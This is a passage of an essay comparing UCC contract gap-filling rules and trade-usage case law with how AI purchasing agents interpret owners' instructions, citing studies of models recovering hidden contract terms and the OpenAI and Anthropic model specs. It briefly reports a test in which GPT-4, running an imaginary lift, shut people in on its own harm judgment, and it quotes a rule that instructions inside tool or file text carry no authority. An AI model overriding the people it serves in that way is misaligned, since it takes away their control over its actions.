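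Schwartz and Scott agree that a court needs context. If a chemical company orders "a structure" of certain dimensions to store dangerous chemicals, a gazebo will not do, but nobody could tell that from the word "structure" alone. They think the parties can usually put enough context in the contract, for example in an opening clause describing the buyer's business or in a list of definitions. The dispute is therefore largely about who should supply the context and at whose expense. Schwartz and Scott also limit their theory to contracts between sophisticated firms.

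Much of the formalist argument does not apply to AI agents. A firm's lawyers draft a contract knowing how a court will read it, whereas a restaurant owner types one line to an agent between other jobs. The agent can search extra evidence, such as a year of past orders, in seconds and without a trial. The owner also has no reason to exploit an ambiguity against the agent.

Predictability still matters, since the owner needs to know how the agent will read the next message. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. Told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model shut the doors on a couple who wanted to go to the lobby. It later let them out, reasoning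 that continued confinement might do more harm than good. The paper also reports tests of a panel of models on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. The models agreed more often about whether a rule had been followed when the prompt told them how to interpret it, or when an automated process had first rewritten ambiguous rules. Such agreement makes an agent easier to predict, though it doesn't show that the agent's reading is right.

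Formalists respect the parties' choice of interpretive method, and the same principle applies to agents. An owner can write, "Take my instructions literally and ask me about anything else." This works like a merger clause, and the agent should not fill gaps from custom, however well it knows the trade.

Contextual reading works only when there is some context to read. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, imagines a buyer's AI agent and a supplier's AI agent that close a deal overnight, and their principals later dispute an ambiguous term. A judge would normally favour the reading that fits the parties' past conduct and shared practice. But two agents that have never dealt with each other and are working from loose instructions may have no past conduct or shared practice for the judge to consider.

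### How much the rest of the document reveals

Legal scholars have long assumed that a contract offers little evidence on a point it doesn't mention, so a judge must fill the gap with default rules, custom or policy. Arbel and Hoffman tested this assumption. They took real contracts, hid a term the parties had agreed on, described a dispute that the term would settle, and asked readers to choose among four possible outcomes. The hidden term determined the correct answer, and random guessing would score 25%.

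Their main study used three contracts from American court files. In one, a rapper cancels a concert after a fall, and the booking agency still wants its commission. The hidden term gives the agency its commission whatever the reason for the cancellation, unless the agency's own gross negligence caused it. In another, an injured worker accepts $60,000 from his employer without telling his lawyers, who claim their full percentage under a hidden term about settlements. In the third, a tea company tells its supplier to expect an order for 110,000 extra bottles and then refuses to take them. The hidden term requires the company to pay for stock the supplier produced in response to either a forecast or a purchase order.

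The 465 lay readers chose the right outcome 55% of the time. The 77 law students did slightly better, and the 48 lawyers and judges scored 59%, but the differences between the human groups were not statistically significant. Six AI models, among the strongest available when the study began, together scored 88%, with individual models ranging from 70% to 100%.

A follow-up question tested whether readers who got the outcome right also knew the hidden term's details. About 26% of people answered both questions correctly, compared with 54% of the model runs. In the bottle case, the models correctly said in 84 runs that the tea company had to pay, but they never identified the right price. They nearly always chose the contract price, which appeared prominently in the first section. The hidden term instead allowed the supplier to charge the current price or the cost of materials and storage. Reading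 the rest of a document can mislead if a conspicuous figure seems to answer the question.

Arbel and Hoffman then checked where the models' answers came from. Given only a contract's title and the dispute, the models still scored 68%. Accuracy didn't fall on the lawyers' fee and the bottles, but it dropped almost to chance on the rapper's contract. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%, because the models often stuck to what such contracts usually provide. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and one-third from the particular contract's wording. So the models were largely filling the gap from what they had learned in training about the practice of other contracting parties.

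A larger test used 119 commercial contracts, most filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. The models recovered the hidden term 87% of the time. They were right on 98% of promissory notes and 95% of credit agreements, which tend to follow standard forms, but on only 76% of employment agreements and 61% of promises to cover another party's losses. Memorization doesn't seem to explain the scores, because the two models with published training cutoffs did about as well on contracts filed after those dates as they did overall.

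### Terms that depart from the usual deal

The 119 hidden terms either matched the usual market or legal default or departed from it. The models recovered 93.6% of the first group but only 59.8% of the second, which is the most important result for AI agents. A reader who knew only the usual terms would have scored close to zero on the second group, so the models clearly learned something from the rest of each contract. Arbel and Hoffman treat the split as suggestive because an AI model classified the terms, and experts might classify some of them differently.

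The overall score implies that roughly 82 of every 100 hidden terms followed the default. The models would get about 5 of those 82 wrong, and about 7 of the other 18. Unusual terms would make up less than a fifth of the gaps but account for more than half of the mistakes. A developer who looked only at the average would not see this, and principals who want something different from their neighbours would be worse off.

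Asking a second model is a weak safeguard, because the models tended to fail on the same contracts. All six got the same five wrong, and on two of these they all chose the same wrong answer. The classifying model classified all five hidden terms as reversing a convention. One licence, for example, let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without asking the owner.

Arbel and Hoffman also warn that they created their gaps by hiding terms that people had written. Their test most resembles a case in which the parties agreed on something but failed to record it. It provides little evidence about points that the parties disagreed on or did not want a court to decide. A written term may also leave traces elsewhere in the document. Under another section of the rapper's contract, for example, cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. Arbel and Hoffman are unsure whether terms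 that people never write down would be easier or harder to predict. People may leave out what is obvious, which would make real gaps easier to predict, but the gaps that reach a court may involve events nobody foresaw.

### Critics of machine interpretation

Arbel and Hoffman quote James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein, who doubt that experiments can validate machine interpretation at all. They argue that legal meaning has no accessible ground truth against which anyone could check a model's answer. The hidden terms are a good reply to this objection only where the parties really did agree on something, because otherwise there is no answer to recover.

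Other objections concern reliability. Jonathan Choi found that models' legal judgements vary with the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. Arbel and Hoffman recalculated some of his results. In two of his five scenarios, rewording the question changed GPT-4.1's verdict in at most 3% of 2,000 versions, but in two others the verdicts split almost evenly. Arbel and Hoffman reply that people asked similar questions disagreed with one another about as much as the models varied. Brandon Waldon and colleagues add that users can steer a model towards the answer they already prefer.

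Arbel and Hoffman would keep judges and let each side submit a model's prediction as evidence. That side would have to disclose the model, the prompt and the settings so that the other side could run a competing query. Parties could also name a model in the contract before any dispute. These safeguards depend on an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes. A purchasing agent that decides what "chicken" means has no opponent, and its owner may not learn how it read the word until the delivery arrives.

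### Gaps that nobody points out

Arbel and Hoffman told every reader where the gap was, but an agent at work usually has to notice it without help. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They compiled 60 requirements that a developer might have, 20 for each of three kinds of AI application: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, so they could compare how often a model met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it did not.

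Three models from 2024 and early 2025 guessed 41.1% of the unstated requirements, where a requirement counts as guessed if a model meets it in at least 98% of its answers. They did best on format requirements, at 70.7%, probably because developers train models to follow common conventions such as opening with a summary. They did worst on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, at 22.9%. For example, a travel adviser should mention visas if the trip is abroad and bad weather if it is likely. The purchasing agent's hardest gaps are also conditional, such as what to do if the supplier has only 30 kg.

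The guesses were also unstable. They varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as performance on stated requirements. When a developer replaced one version of a model with the next, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. One 2024 update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text, with no change to the prompt. A restaurant whose agent has always ordered thighs could start receiving whole birds after an update, even though the owner typed the same message.

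Stating every requirement was not a reliable fix. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but when a prompt contained 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Yang and colleagues got better results from a program that searched for the requirements worth stating. The program shortened the prompts by more than 40% and raised performance by 3.8% on average. Developers were worse at choosing requirements by hand, since the models already met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told.

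Today's models are much more capable, so these rates are probably too low. The study also counted a requirement as important if one of three reviewers thought so, and it did not observe developers at work. But newer models still take their defaults from training, and each release can change them. This and the results on hidden contract terms suggest that principals should focus their instructions on where they differ from usual practice. A restaurant that wants whole birds when most of its neighbours want thighs should say so every time. One that wants thighs can probably leave the cut unspecified if somebody checks the first order after each update.

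## Ranking the sources that can fill a gap

When the rest of an instruction doesn't settle a point, outside sources may support different answers. For example, the restaurant may have bought thighs in its last ten orders while most restaurants in the city buy whole birds. American sales law ranks such sources in section 1-303 of the UCC, and an AI agent could use a similar ranking with some changes.

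### The order in the UCC

The New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014) covers three kinds of conduct. A course of performance is how the parties have acted under the contract in question. It exists only if the contract calls for one party to perform repeatedly, such as by making a delivery every Friday, and the other party knew what the performance was, had a chance to object, and either accepted it or didn't object.

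A course of dealing is how the same parties acted in earlier transactions with each other. It counts if it fairly gives them a common basis for understanding each other's words. Farnsworth points out in *Unification of Sales Law* (1984) that one earlier transaction is not enough. A single occasion cannot amount to a course of performance either.

A usage of trade is a practice that people in a place, vocation or trade observe so regularly that the parties may expect it to apply to their own deal. A party that relies on a usage has to prove it.

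All of this conduct may explain the words of a contract, add to its terms or qualify them. A judge must first try to read the express terms and all the conduct as consistent with each other. If no reasonable reading does that, express terms prevail over any conduct, course of performance prevails over course of dealing, and course of dealing prevails over usage of trade.

Suppose the restaurant signs a one-year contract with a supplier for "chicken, 50 kg every Friday". Suppliers in the city normally send whole birds. Under earlier contracts this supplier sent thighs. Since January it has sent breast fillets, and the chef has checked and accepted every delivery. The contract doesn't mention the cut, so the current practice of sending fillets prevails over both the earlier practice and the city's custom. If the contract had specified thighs, the written term would prevail, because "thighs"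 can't reasonably be read to mean fillets. Even then the restaurant might have trouble complaining, because section 1-303 also lets a court treat a course of performance as evidence that a party waived or modified a term, if the party with a right to object knowingly accepted the performance.

The UCC's default rules rank below usage. In the official comments to an earlier version of the section, published by the Hawaii State Legislature, the drafters explain that rules for points the parties never considered give way to the practice of the trade. Mandatory rules, such as the requirement to put certain contracts in writing, don't give way to usage.

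### Why closer evidence ranks higher

The ranking favours evidence that comes from these parties and this deal. The parties chose the express terms for this deal, and their conduct under it shows how they understood those terms before a dispute gave either of them a reason to prefer one reading. Earlier dealings involve the same people, but their needs may have changed since. Usage comes from other people. Farnsworth notes that courts may hold a newcomer to a trade usage he has never heard of, whereas everyone knows about their own earlier dealings.

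A restaurant's own history can quickly outweigh the habits of its neighbours. Suppose again that 80 of every 100 restaurants prefer thighs and 20 prefer whole birds, and that each restaurant orders its preferred cut nine times out of ten. Before seeing any orders, an agent should think it 20% likely that a given restaurant prefers whole birds. After one order for whole birds, the probability is (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69%. After two, it is about 95%. One order is enough to outweigh the city's custom, but it leaves almost a one-in-three chance of error, which is a good reason to require more than one occasion.

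The UCC's order is a rule of thumb for this kind of reasoning, and other legal systems work without it. The article on usage in the UN convention on international sales, which Farnsworth discusses alongside the UCC, binds the parties both to practices they have established between themselves and to widely known usages of their trade, without ranking one above the other.

### Usage and plain words

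Usage can change even the meaning of a number. In *Hurst v. W. J. Lake & Co.*, a 1932 Oregon case, two traders disagreed about whether a protein content just under 50% counted as "less than 50%." According to StudyBuddy Pro's summary, *Hurst v. W.J. Lake & Co*, Lake agreed to buy 350 tons of horse meat scraps from Hurst, with a discount of $5 a ton if they contained less than 50% protein. The disputed scraps tested between 49.53% and 49.96%. Lake paid $45 a ton for them instead of $50, and Hurst sued for the difference, which was at most $1,750.

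Hurst alleged that traders in these scraps counted anything from 49.5% upwards as 50%, and that Lake knew it. The Oregon Supreme Court held that Hurst was entitled to prove this. Lake was plainly right on an ordinary reading, but if the trade rounded to the nearest whole number, all the disputed results came to 50%.

Farnsworth groups *Hurst* with an 1832 English case in which a "thousand" rabbits meant 1,200. He treats both as interpretation only, because the usage just determined what the parties meant by a number they had written down. The UCC also reads trade practice into contracts, a policy known as incorporation. Its drafters rejected what they called the "lay-dictionary" reading of a commercial agreement. Under a dictionary reading, Lake would have received a 10% discount for a shortfall of less than half a percentage point, which neither trader would have expected if Hurst was right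 about their trade.

### Usage against a written price or quantity

Courts have had more difficulty with practices that make an exception to a written term. In *Columbia Nitrogen v. Royster*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1971, Columbia Nitrogen had agreed to buy at least 31,000 tons of phosphate a year for three years. Phosphate prices soon fell sharply, and Columbia ordered less than the minimum in the first year. Royster sued and won $750,000.

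Columbia wanted to show that people in the fertiliser trade treat written prices and quantities as mere projections, because crops, weather and government farm programmes are hard to predict. It also offered evidence that Royster, as the buyer in earlier deals between the two companies, had taken less than it agreed to. The trial judge excluded all of this evidence. The appeal court held that the exclusion was a mistake, set the judgment aside and ordered a new trial. It reasoned that the contract had no term on what should happen in a falling market, so a practice of adjusting prices and quantities could be consistent with it.

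In *Nanakuli v. Shell* (1981), a paving company in Hawaii bought asphalt from Shell at "Shell's posted price at time of delivery". At the start of 1974, Shell raised that price from $44 to $76 a ton. Nanakuli had already bid for paving work based on the old price. It argued that asphalt suppliers in Hawaii customarily gave price protection, meaning they held the old price for work that a paver had already bid for. Shell had done this for Nanakuli in 1970 and 1971. A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800, the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the appeal court restored it. The appeal court held that usage may modify a written term as long as it "does not totally negate it".

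Defenders of these decisions can point to how the trades worked. A Hawaiian paver usually bid a fixed price to a government customer, so an unprotected price rise would have cost Nanakuli $32 on every ton it had already committed. If everybody in the business knew that suppliers absorbed such rises for a while, neither side had much reason to write it down. On this view, a judge who reads only the posted-price clause enforces a deal the parties never made.

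Critics answer that the usage displaced the text. They read a "posted price at time of delivery" of $76 as $76, and a "minimum" of 31,000 tons as a minimum rather than a projection. The reasoning in *Columbia Nitrogen* would also apply to almost any contract, because almost every contract is silent about exceptions to its own terms. If silence about an exception leaves room for one, a written term can prevail only when the parties have listed everything that might qualify it. Schwartz and Scott's example of a "minimum" that the trade treats as an estimate raises this problem.

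Lisa Bernstein, who studies merchants' private courts, adds that firms often make concessions to keep a good customer without meaning to give up their written rights if the relationship breaks down. Shell similarly argued that its two earlier concessions were waivers and did not show what the contract meant.

Other courts have read the same statute more strictly. In a 1969 New York case, an oil company had ended a service station's franchise on 90 days' notice, as the contract allowed. The operator offered to prove that companies in the industry renewed franchises unless the operator had broken the terms. The court refused to hear the evidence because the contract dealt with termination completely. Farnsworth observes that this court and the one in *Columbia Nitrogen* both asked whether the usage was consistent with the contract but applied the test inconsistently. He also finds it unclear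 how a usage could "qualify" a term, as the UCC permits, and still be consistent with it.

*Nanakuli* is the easier of the two decisions to defend. The posted price still applied to most deliveries, and the exception covered only work that a paver had already bid for when the price rose. Nanakuli could rely on Shell's conduct under the same contract as well as on trade usage. The usage Columbia alleged would have given the minimum in its contract very little effect, and its best evidence was probably Royster's conduct in the earlier deals.

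### A ranking for AI agents

An AI agent's sources roughly match those in the UCC. In the table, each source prevails over those below it, as long as everything in the first three rows comes from the owner.

| Source | Nearest match in the UCC | What it might show about the chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections during this task | A new express term | The owner rejects a draft order for breast fillets |
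| The current instruction | Express terms | 50 kg of chicken, for Friday |
| Standing instructions and project files from the owner | Older express terms | "Free-range only" |
| Past tasks for this owner | Course of dealing | Thighs in the last ten orders |
| The practice of the trade | Usage of trade | Most restaurants nearby buy whole birds |
| The model's own habits from training | The UCC's default rules | Whatever the model tends to choose |

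Corrections come first because an owner who writes "no, not fillets" has given a new instruction, which replaces whatever it contradicts. Strictly, a course of performance requires repeated performance under one agreement, so a single order for Friday cannot create one. A standing request for chicken every week could, if the owner looked at each delivery and accepted it. That course of performance would rank above orders from before the request but below the owner's words.

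The agent should start, as a judge would, by looking for a reading that satisfies every source. The message, the standing instructions and the past orders fit together, so the agent orders 50 kg of free-range thighs. Only the trade's usual practice conflicts with them, and it ranks below the restaurant's own history. But a source that is outranked on one point may still settle another. If nothing from the owner indicates when on Friday the chicken should arrive, and kitchens in the city take deliveries before ten in the morning, the agent can ask the supplier to deliver before ten.

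Now suppose the owner writes, "50 kg of chicken for Friday, as cheap as you can." The message alone would permit caged birds, but the agent should read it as a request for the cheapest free-range birds, because that reading gives effect to both the message and the standing instruction. If the owner writes "any chicken will do, free-range or not", no reading gives effect to both, so the newer message prevails for this order. The standing instruction still applies next week.

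*Hurst* and *Columbia Nitrogen* suggest how far usage should affect the owner's numbers. If the supplier packs thighs in trays weighing 49.7 kg in total, and everybody in the trade would call that 50 kg, the agent can accept the delivery. If the owner wrote "spend no more than $300", the agent should not spend $315, even if buyers commonly treat budgets as estimates. A spending limit restricts the agent's authority, so custom deserves less weight there. The agent can also ask the owner, whereas by the time Columbia and Royster reached court, each stood to gain or lose money depending on the answer.

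The UCC ranks evidence about what two equal parties agreed. An AI agent may also have to rank the people who instruct it, because some have more authority than others. Suppose the owner has ruled out a supplier and the chef later types an order naming it. The chef's message is newer and more specific, but the owner has more authority, so the agent should refuse to use that supplier and tell the chef why. A newer instruction replaces an older one only when it comes from someone with at least as much authority.

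The agent also has to distinguish what the owner wants, which it learns from its history with the owner, from what the supplier will understand, which it learns from the restaurant's history with the supplier. If the owner asks for "chicken" and means thighs, but this supplier has always sent whole birds for orders of "chicken", the agent should write "thighs" on the order form.

### Silence and the agent's own guesses

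The match with the UCC is most doubtful when an agent takes silence for approval. Suppose the agent itself chose thighs for the first order, nobody objected, and it has since ordered thighs nine more times. However long the history, silence counts under the UCC only if the other party knew what was happening and could have objected. If the deliveries go straight to the kitchen and the owner pays a monthly bill that lists only "poultry", the owner never knew. The chef did know, but may have assumed that the owner had picked the thighs.

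The calculation about whole birds treated each order as fresh evidence of what the restaurant wanted. The agent's nine repeats are not fresh evidence, because they all follow from its first guess. An agent that counted them would grow steadily more confident even though nobody had told it anything. In a 1938 railway case that Farnsworth cites, a federal court similarly held that if parties mistakenly follow a practice that violates their agreement, a court should not perpetuate the error.

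An agent can guard against this by recording who made each choice and who saw it. Suppose the owner asked for thighs in two of the ten orders, read and approved a draft that specified thighs in three, and nobody looked at the other five. The two statements and three informed acceptances are good evidence. If nobody looked at any of the ten, the agent has no course of dealing on the cut, and whole birds, which are customary in the trade, become a serious candidate again. The agent should then check with the owner, because the kitchen has evidently been cooking thighs for months and a sudden switch could ruin Friday's menu.

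Even informed silence may mean less here than it does between merchants. A merchant who accepts the wrong goods usually loses money and so has a reason to complain. An owner who would slightly prefer another cut may not bother to send a message on a busy evening. Such silence shows that the owner finds thighs acceptable, which justifies ordering them again but not turning down the supplier's good offer on breast fillets without telling the owner.

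### What developers tell their models

Companies that build AI models have written their own rules for handling unstated wishes and conflicting instructions. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it reorganised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions must understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

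A chain of command resolves conflicts between instructions. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, root rules come first and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by those of the developer who built the application, then the user's, and finally guidelines. A later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one from the same level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain fundamentally unchanged.

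The levels resemble the UCC's distinction between mandatory and default rules. Root rules are mandatory, while guidelines are defaults that context can displace, as when a user permits swearing by asking for a realistic pirate. OpenAI also has defaults that give way only to explicit words, a category the UCC drafters' comments don't mention. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one from the new version. Models should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer asks for a particular perspective, and they should not infer that request from what they think the person wants to hear. An owner could protect a spending limit the same way, by writing that only an explicit message can raise it.

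Under the 2025 version, text from files, web pages and other tools has no authority unless an instruction gives it some. This affects how the agent ranks project files. A purchasing policy counts as an instruction if the owner told the agent to follow it. A supplier's brochure in the same folder is only information, even if it contains the sentence "Always order by the case."

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the new version's section on memories, past conversations and other context. A preference the model has inferred may never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level. The model should distinguish what the user said from what it concluded, and it should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. A request for whole birds for a Christmas party is therefore weak evidence of what the user wants on an ordinary Friday.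 Before using remembered information, the model should also consider whether it is out of date or easy to misunderstand.

This is stricter than the UCC as the court applied it in *Columbia Nitrogen*, because under it no inferred habit could turn an explicit minimum into an estimate. It doesn't completely remove the difficulty Farnsworth found in the word "qualify". An agent interprets the message if it reads "as cheap as you can" to mean the cheapest free-range birds, and overrides it if it reads "no more than $300" to mean about $300, but it could describe either reading as respecting the spirit of the instruction.

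OpenAI limits what a model may do to follow that spirit. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how a user might respond to information or consequences they have overlooked, and it may raise these with the user. It should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. An agent that expects the owner to regret buying frozen chicken can say so before ordering, but it should not order fresh chicken based on that prediction.

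Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a similar aim. Anthropic wants Claude to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, to consider the goal behind it, and to meet standards the user would not think to state, much as a conscientious professional would. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should probably point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them, and it should keep to the user's programming language. Anthropic also warns against guessing too freely at what a user "really" wants, and it wants Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

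The two companies differ more on conflicts. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, an agent normally follows the later of two conflicting instructions from the same level. Under Anthropic's rule, if an operator (a business that deploys Claude) gives two conflicting instructions and one is more permissive, Claude should follow the more cautious one. Suppose a restaurant chain's instructions first forbid substitutes and later allow them. The agent would follow the newer message under OpenAI's rule and the ban under Anthropic's. The newer message is more likely to reflect what the chain wants now, but it could be a slip, and following the ban would only leave a delivery short while the agent asks for a correction.

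Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action more broadly with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. An owner can more easily predict how an agent will rank sources if the agent follows rules. But a fixed ranking cannot determine whether ten unread invoices amount to approval, so the agent still needs judgement to apply it.

A published rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier Spec, overall compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the company acknowledged in October 2026 that its models still do not fully reflect the document. A restaurant owner can check in a few minutes whether her agent ranks a standing instruction above past orders. She can add an instruction that contradicts those orders, ask for a draft order without mentioning the point, and see which one the agent follows.

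## Establishing what the practice is

The UCC's ranking depends on somebody being able to find out what a trade's practice is. The restaurant's past orders are on file, but there is no such record of what restaurants in the city normally do. An AI agent that orders thighs because "most restaurants buy thighs" makes the same sort of claim as a litigant who relies on a trade usage, but usually nobody is there to ask the agent for evidence.

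### What a party has to prove

English courts once required a custom to be ancient and universal, but the UCC requires only that it be regularly observed. According to the official comments published by the Hawaii State Legislature, a new practice can qualify, and so can one that "the great majority of decent dealers" follow while others cut corners. The drafters didn't specify what percentage counts as a "great majority."

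A regular practice can still have vague limits. Suppose every poultry supplier in the city treats a slightly light delivery as a full one, but some allow up to 2% under the ordered weight and others up to 5%. The comments allow a party relying on such a practice the smallest variation shown, so a supplier could deliver 49 kg against an order for 50 kg, but not 47.5 kg.

The other side must also have had reason to know of the practice. A habit that three wholesalers share privately does not bind their customers. (Who belongs to a trade, and so ought to know its habits, is a separate question.)

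The UCC treats the existence and scope of a usage as facts, but they are hard to prove. Bernstein (2015), in *Custom in the Courts*, quotes a federal appeals court that compared testimony about a trade custom with testimony about the colour of a defendant's hair. Both involve some inference, but the court thought the chain of inference was longer for a custom. A witness can see hair colour, but has to generalise about a custom from many transactions, most of them other people's.

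A party that wants to rely on a usage must notify the other side, which can then look for its own witnesses. An AI agent can give similar notice by naming the practice in its draft order.

### What courts accept as proof

Karl Llewellyn, the UCC's principal drafter, warned that a witness chosen by the seller tends to side with the seller. Early drafts would have sent questions about trade practice to merchant experts instead of lay juries, but the final version left the experts out. Defenders of incorporation nevertheless assumed that parties would prove usages with outside experts, written trade codes or figures on how often people follow a practice.

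To check this, Bernstein started with 173 sales cases from 1970 to 2007 that a standard digest listed under trade usage. She wrote to at least one lawyer in each case to ask for documents, and she obtained court files where that cost less than $150. This gave her much of the record in 63 cases. For another 40 she relied on the judges' opinions, and from the remaining 70 she could learn only what kind of issue the usage concerned.

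Most of the witnesses had a stake in the result. In 63% of the trials where the judge admitted evidence of usage, all of that evidence came from the parties or their employees. Only 31.5% of the trials where the court found that a usage existed had any outside witness, and some of those witnesses were not experts. Courts admitted a trade code in 6% of cases. Nobody in any of the cases presented figures on how often the trade followed the alleged practice.

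*Spurgeon v. Jamieson Motors*, a Montana case from 1974, shows how little evidence could be enough to establish a trade usage. The question was whether sellers of used farm machinery customarily give a warranty. One of the dealer's employees, who had worked with farm machinery for forty years, answered "no" when asked whether it was customary to warrant used combines. Another described the dealer's own policy of splitting repair costs on newer models and agreed that this was "pretty much standard" in the business. The court found that the usage existed.

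Better evidence didn't noticeably help. Courts found a usage in 85% of the trials where only the parties and their employees testified about it and in 73% of those with outside witnesses or a trade code, but the difference was not statistically significant. Usage arguments also worked well against motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. In 83% of the cases where such an argument defeated the motion, the only evidence of the usage was an employee's written statement. A party with a weak case could therefore allege a custom, avoid an early loss and hope for a better settlement.

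These figures come from reported cases, which are a small and unusual share of all disputes. Bernstein acknowledges that parties may offer different evidence in cases that end without a published opinion. But she points out that in about three-quarters of her cases, one side offered evidence of a usage and the other objected on legal grounds, not because the evidence was too weak. She sees no reason why the evidence in reported cases of this kind would be unusually weak. Her results are good evidence of what proof of custom courts accept, but weaker evidence of how often courts got the custom wrong, because nobody knows what the true customs were.

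Only 9.9% of the cases involved a gap in a written contract. Far more often, a party used custom to reinterpret an existing term, as Columbia Nitrogen did with its minimum. Disputes about gaps may be rarer in the reports because they depend on facts, which appeal courts seldom revisit. Bernstein therefore also searched Illinois court filings from 1999 to 2010. Of 24 relevant cases, one concerned a gap in a written contract and one a gap in a contract formed by conduct. Developers therefore have few worked examples of courts using custom to fill gaps.

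### Merchants who disagreed about their own customs

Courts can fill gaps in contracts with trade customs only if those customs exist. In a 1999 study, Bernstein examined attempts by American merchants' associations in hay, grain and feed, textiles and silk to write down their customs around 1900. She drew on their convention debates, interviews, and merchant associations' testimony on the proposed UCC, and concluded that trade-wide usages were largely a legal fiction. Members of the National Hay Association, for example, could not agree on which bales counted as No. 1 hay, or whether a "carload" meant ten tons or twelve.

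Kraus and Walt (1999), in *In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy*, draw a different conclusion from the same debates. The hay merchants disagreed because No. 1 hay meant different things in different regions, which suggests that each region had its own custom. The UCC's comments expressly allow for local usages. An imprecise custom can also settle some disputes. If merchants disagree about whether a carload is ten or twelve tons, eight tons is still too little and twelve is enough. Kraus and Walt add that trades in 1900 were only beginning to operate nationally, so merchants' disagreements then reveal little about trades today.

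The point about local customs is persuasive, but it limits where custom can help. Kraus and Walt accept that if Bernstein is right, custom could not have helped with a contract between merchants from places with different customs. An AI agent that buys from suppliers in several cities would often face this problem, and a single answer about what "the trade" does would hide the differences between local customs.

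### Favours and obligations

Even a regular practice may be something people do as a favour. Kraus and Walt describe horse sellers who routinely replace a lame horse or refund the price, but who would all testify that they have no duty to. They do it to keep good customers, and may be willing to only because they could refuse a customer who abused it.

In *Merchant law in a merchant court*, her 1996 study of the grain and feed trade, Bernstein calls such practices relationship-preserving norms and distinguishes them from end-game norms, the terms merchants want a neutral third party to apply once they no longer expect to deal with each other. The National Grain and Feed Association has arbitrated disputes between its members since 1896, using arbitrators from the industry. Although these arbitrators know the trade's customs better than any judge, Bernstein found that they did not let trade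 usage, or the parties' own past conduct, vary a written contract or the association's trade rules.

She explains this by saying that merchants want different things from different parts of their arrangement. A grain buyer may be happy to accept a late delivery from a seller who would make similar allowances for him. If a court might later treat that favour as a change to the contract, he has a reason to refuse. Enforcing such practices can therefore discourage people from making allowances. Many of the disputes that reach a tribunal also come after a relationship has ended. In a later study of the cotton trade, Bernstein found that 54% of the cases an appeal board heard between 1975 and 1996 were clearly between parties who did not intend to deal with each other again.

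More data would not necessarily solve the problem. In an example from Bernstein's 2015 article, a seller must deliver 100 bales of hay a month at $50 each, but delivers only 85 after the market price jumps. In a study of 100 similar contracts, buyers accepted 80 bales in a third of them, 100 in another third and 120 in the rest, so a court might infer a usage that "100 bales" means anything from 80 to 120. But the buyers who took 80 bales one month may have received 120 the next, from sellers they trusted. If hay now costs $70, a seller who is about to leave the relationship makes an extra $300 by selling the missing 15 bales elsewhere, and the buyer never receives the shortfall.

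Kraus and Walt reply that courts would not enforce a practice they recognised as a favour, so the only danger is that they will sometimes fail to recognise one. They suppose that most regular behaviour reflects what people believe the contract entitles them to, especially in one-off sales, and that expert witnesses can identify the exceptions. Bernstein points out that this is a guess, and experts were scarce in the cases she studied. At least 43.7% of the cases about a contract's meaning involved parties who had dealt with each other before, and favours are most likely between such parties.

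Their broader defence is that the best way of interpreting contracts minimises the combined cost of writing and misreading them. They accept that courts will probably make more mistakes when they use custom, since a judge can choose the wrong trade as well as misunderstand the right one. But merchants save money when they can use a trade term without spelling out everything it implies. Suppose custom saves $100 of drafting per contract, and a court's mistake about custom costs $50,000. Custom is worth having if one contract in 1,000 ends in such a mistake, because the expected loss is $50 per contract, but not if one in 250 does, because the expected loss is then $200.

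Nobody has measured either number. Bernstein doubts the savings, because most of the trade terms in her cases were easy to define. A "high-quality" pig had a carcass that was 51% lean, and a "good solid stand" of mint roots had at most 10% contamination. Firms that want their words taken literally may even have to write more, to exclude each custom by name. On the grain merchants, Kraus and Walt answer that the association based its trade rules on common practice, so its members get the benefit of custom in written form. Defenders of incorporation, as Gillette (2004) summarises their view, think Bernstein has at most shown that it is inferior under some conditions.

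The distinction between favours and obligations matters differently for an AI purchasing agent than for a court, because a court usually considers a relationship after it has ended, while the agent acts during it. If local restaurants normally accept a slightly short delivery and let the supplier make it up the following week, the agent can probably do the same in ordinary circumstances. But it should not tell the supplier that 45 kg satisfies an order for 50 kg, or write that tolerance into the next contract. If the supplier is about to close, it may not make up the shortfall, so the reason for the practice no longer applies.

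### Whether a custom is a fact

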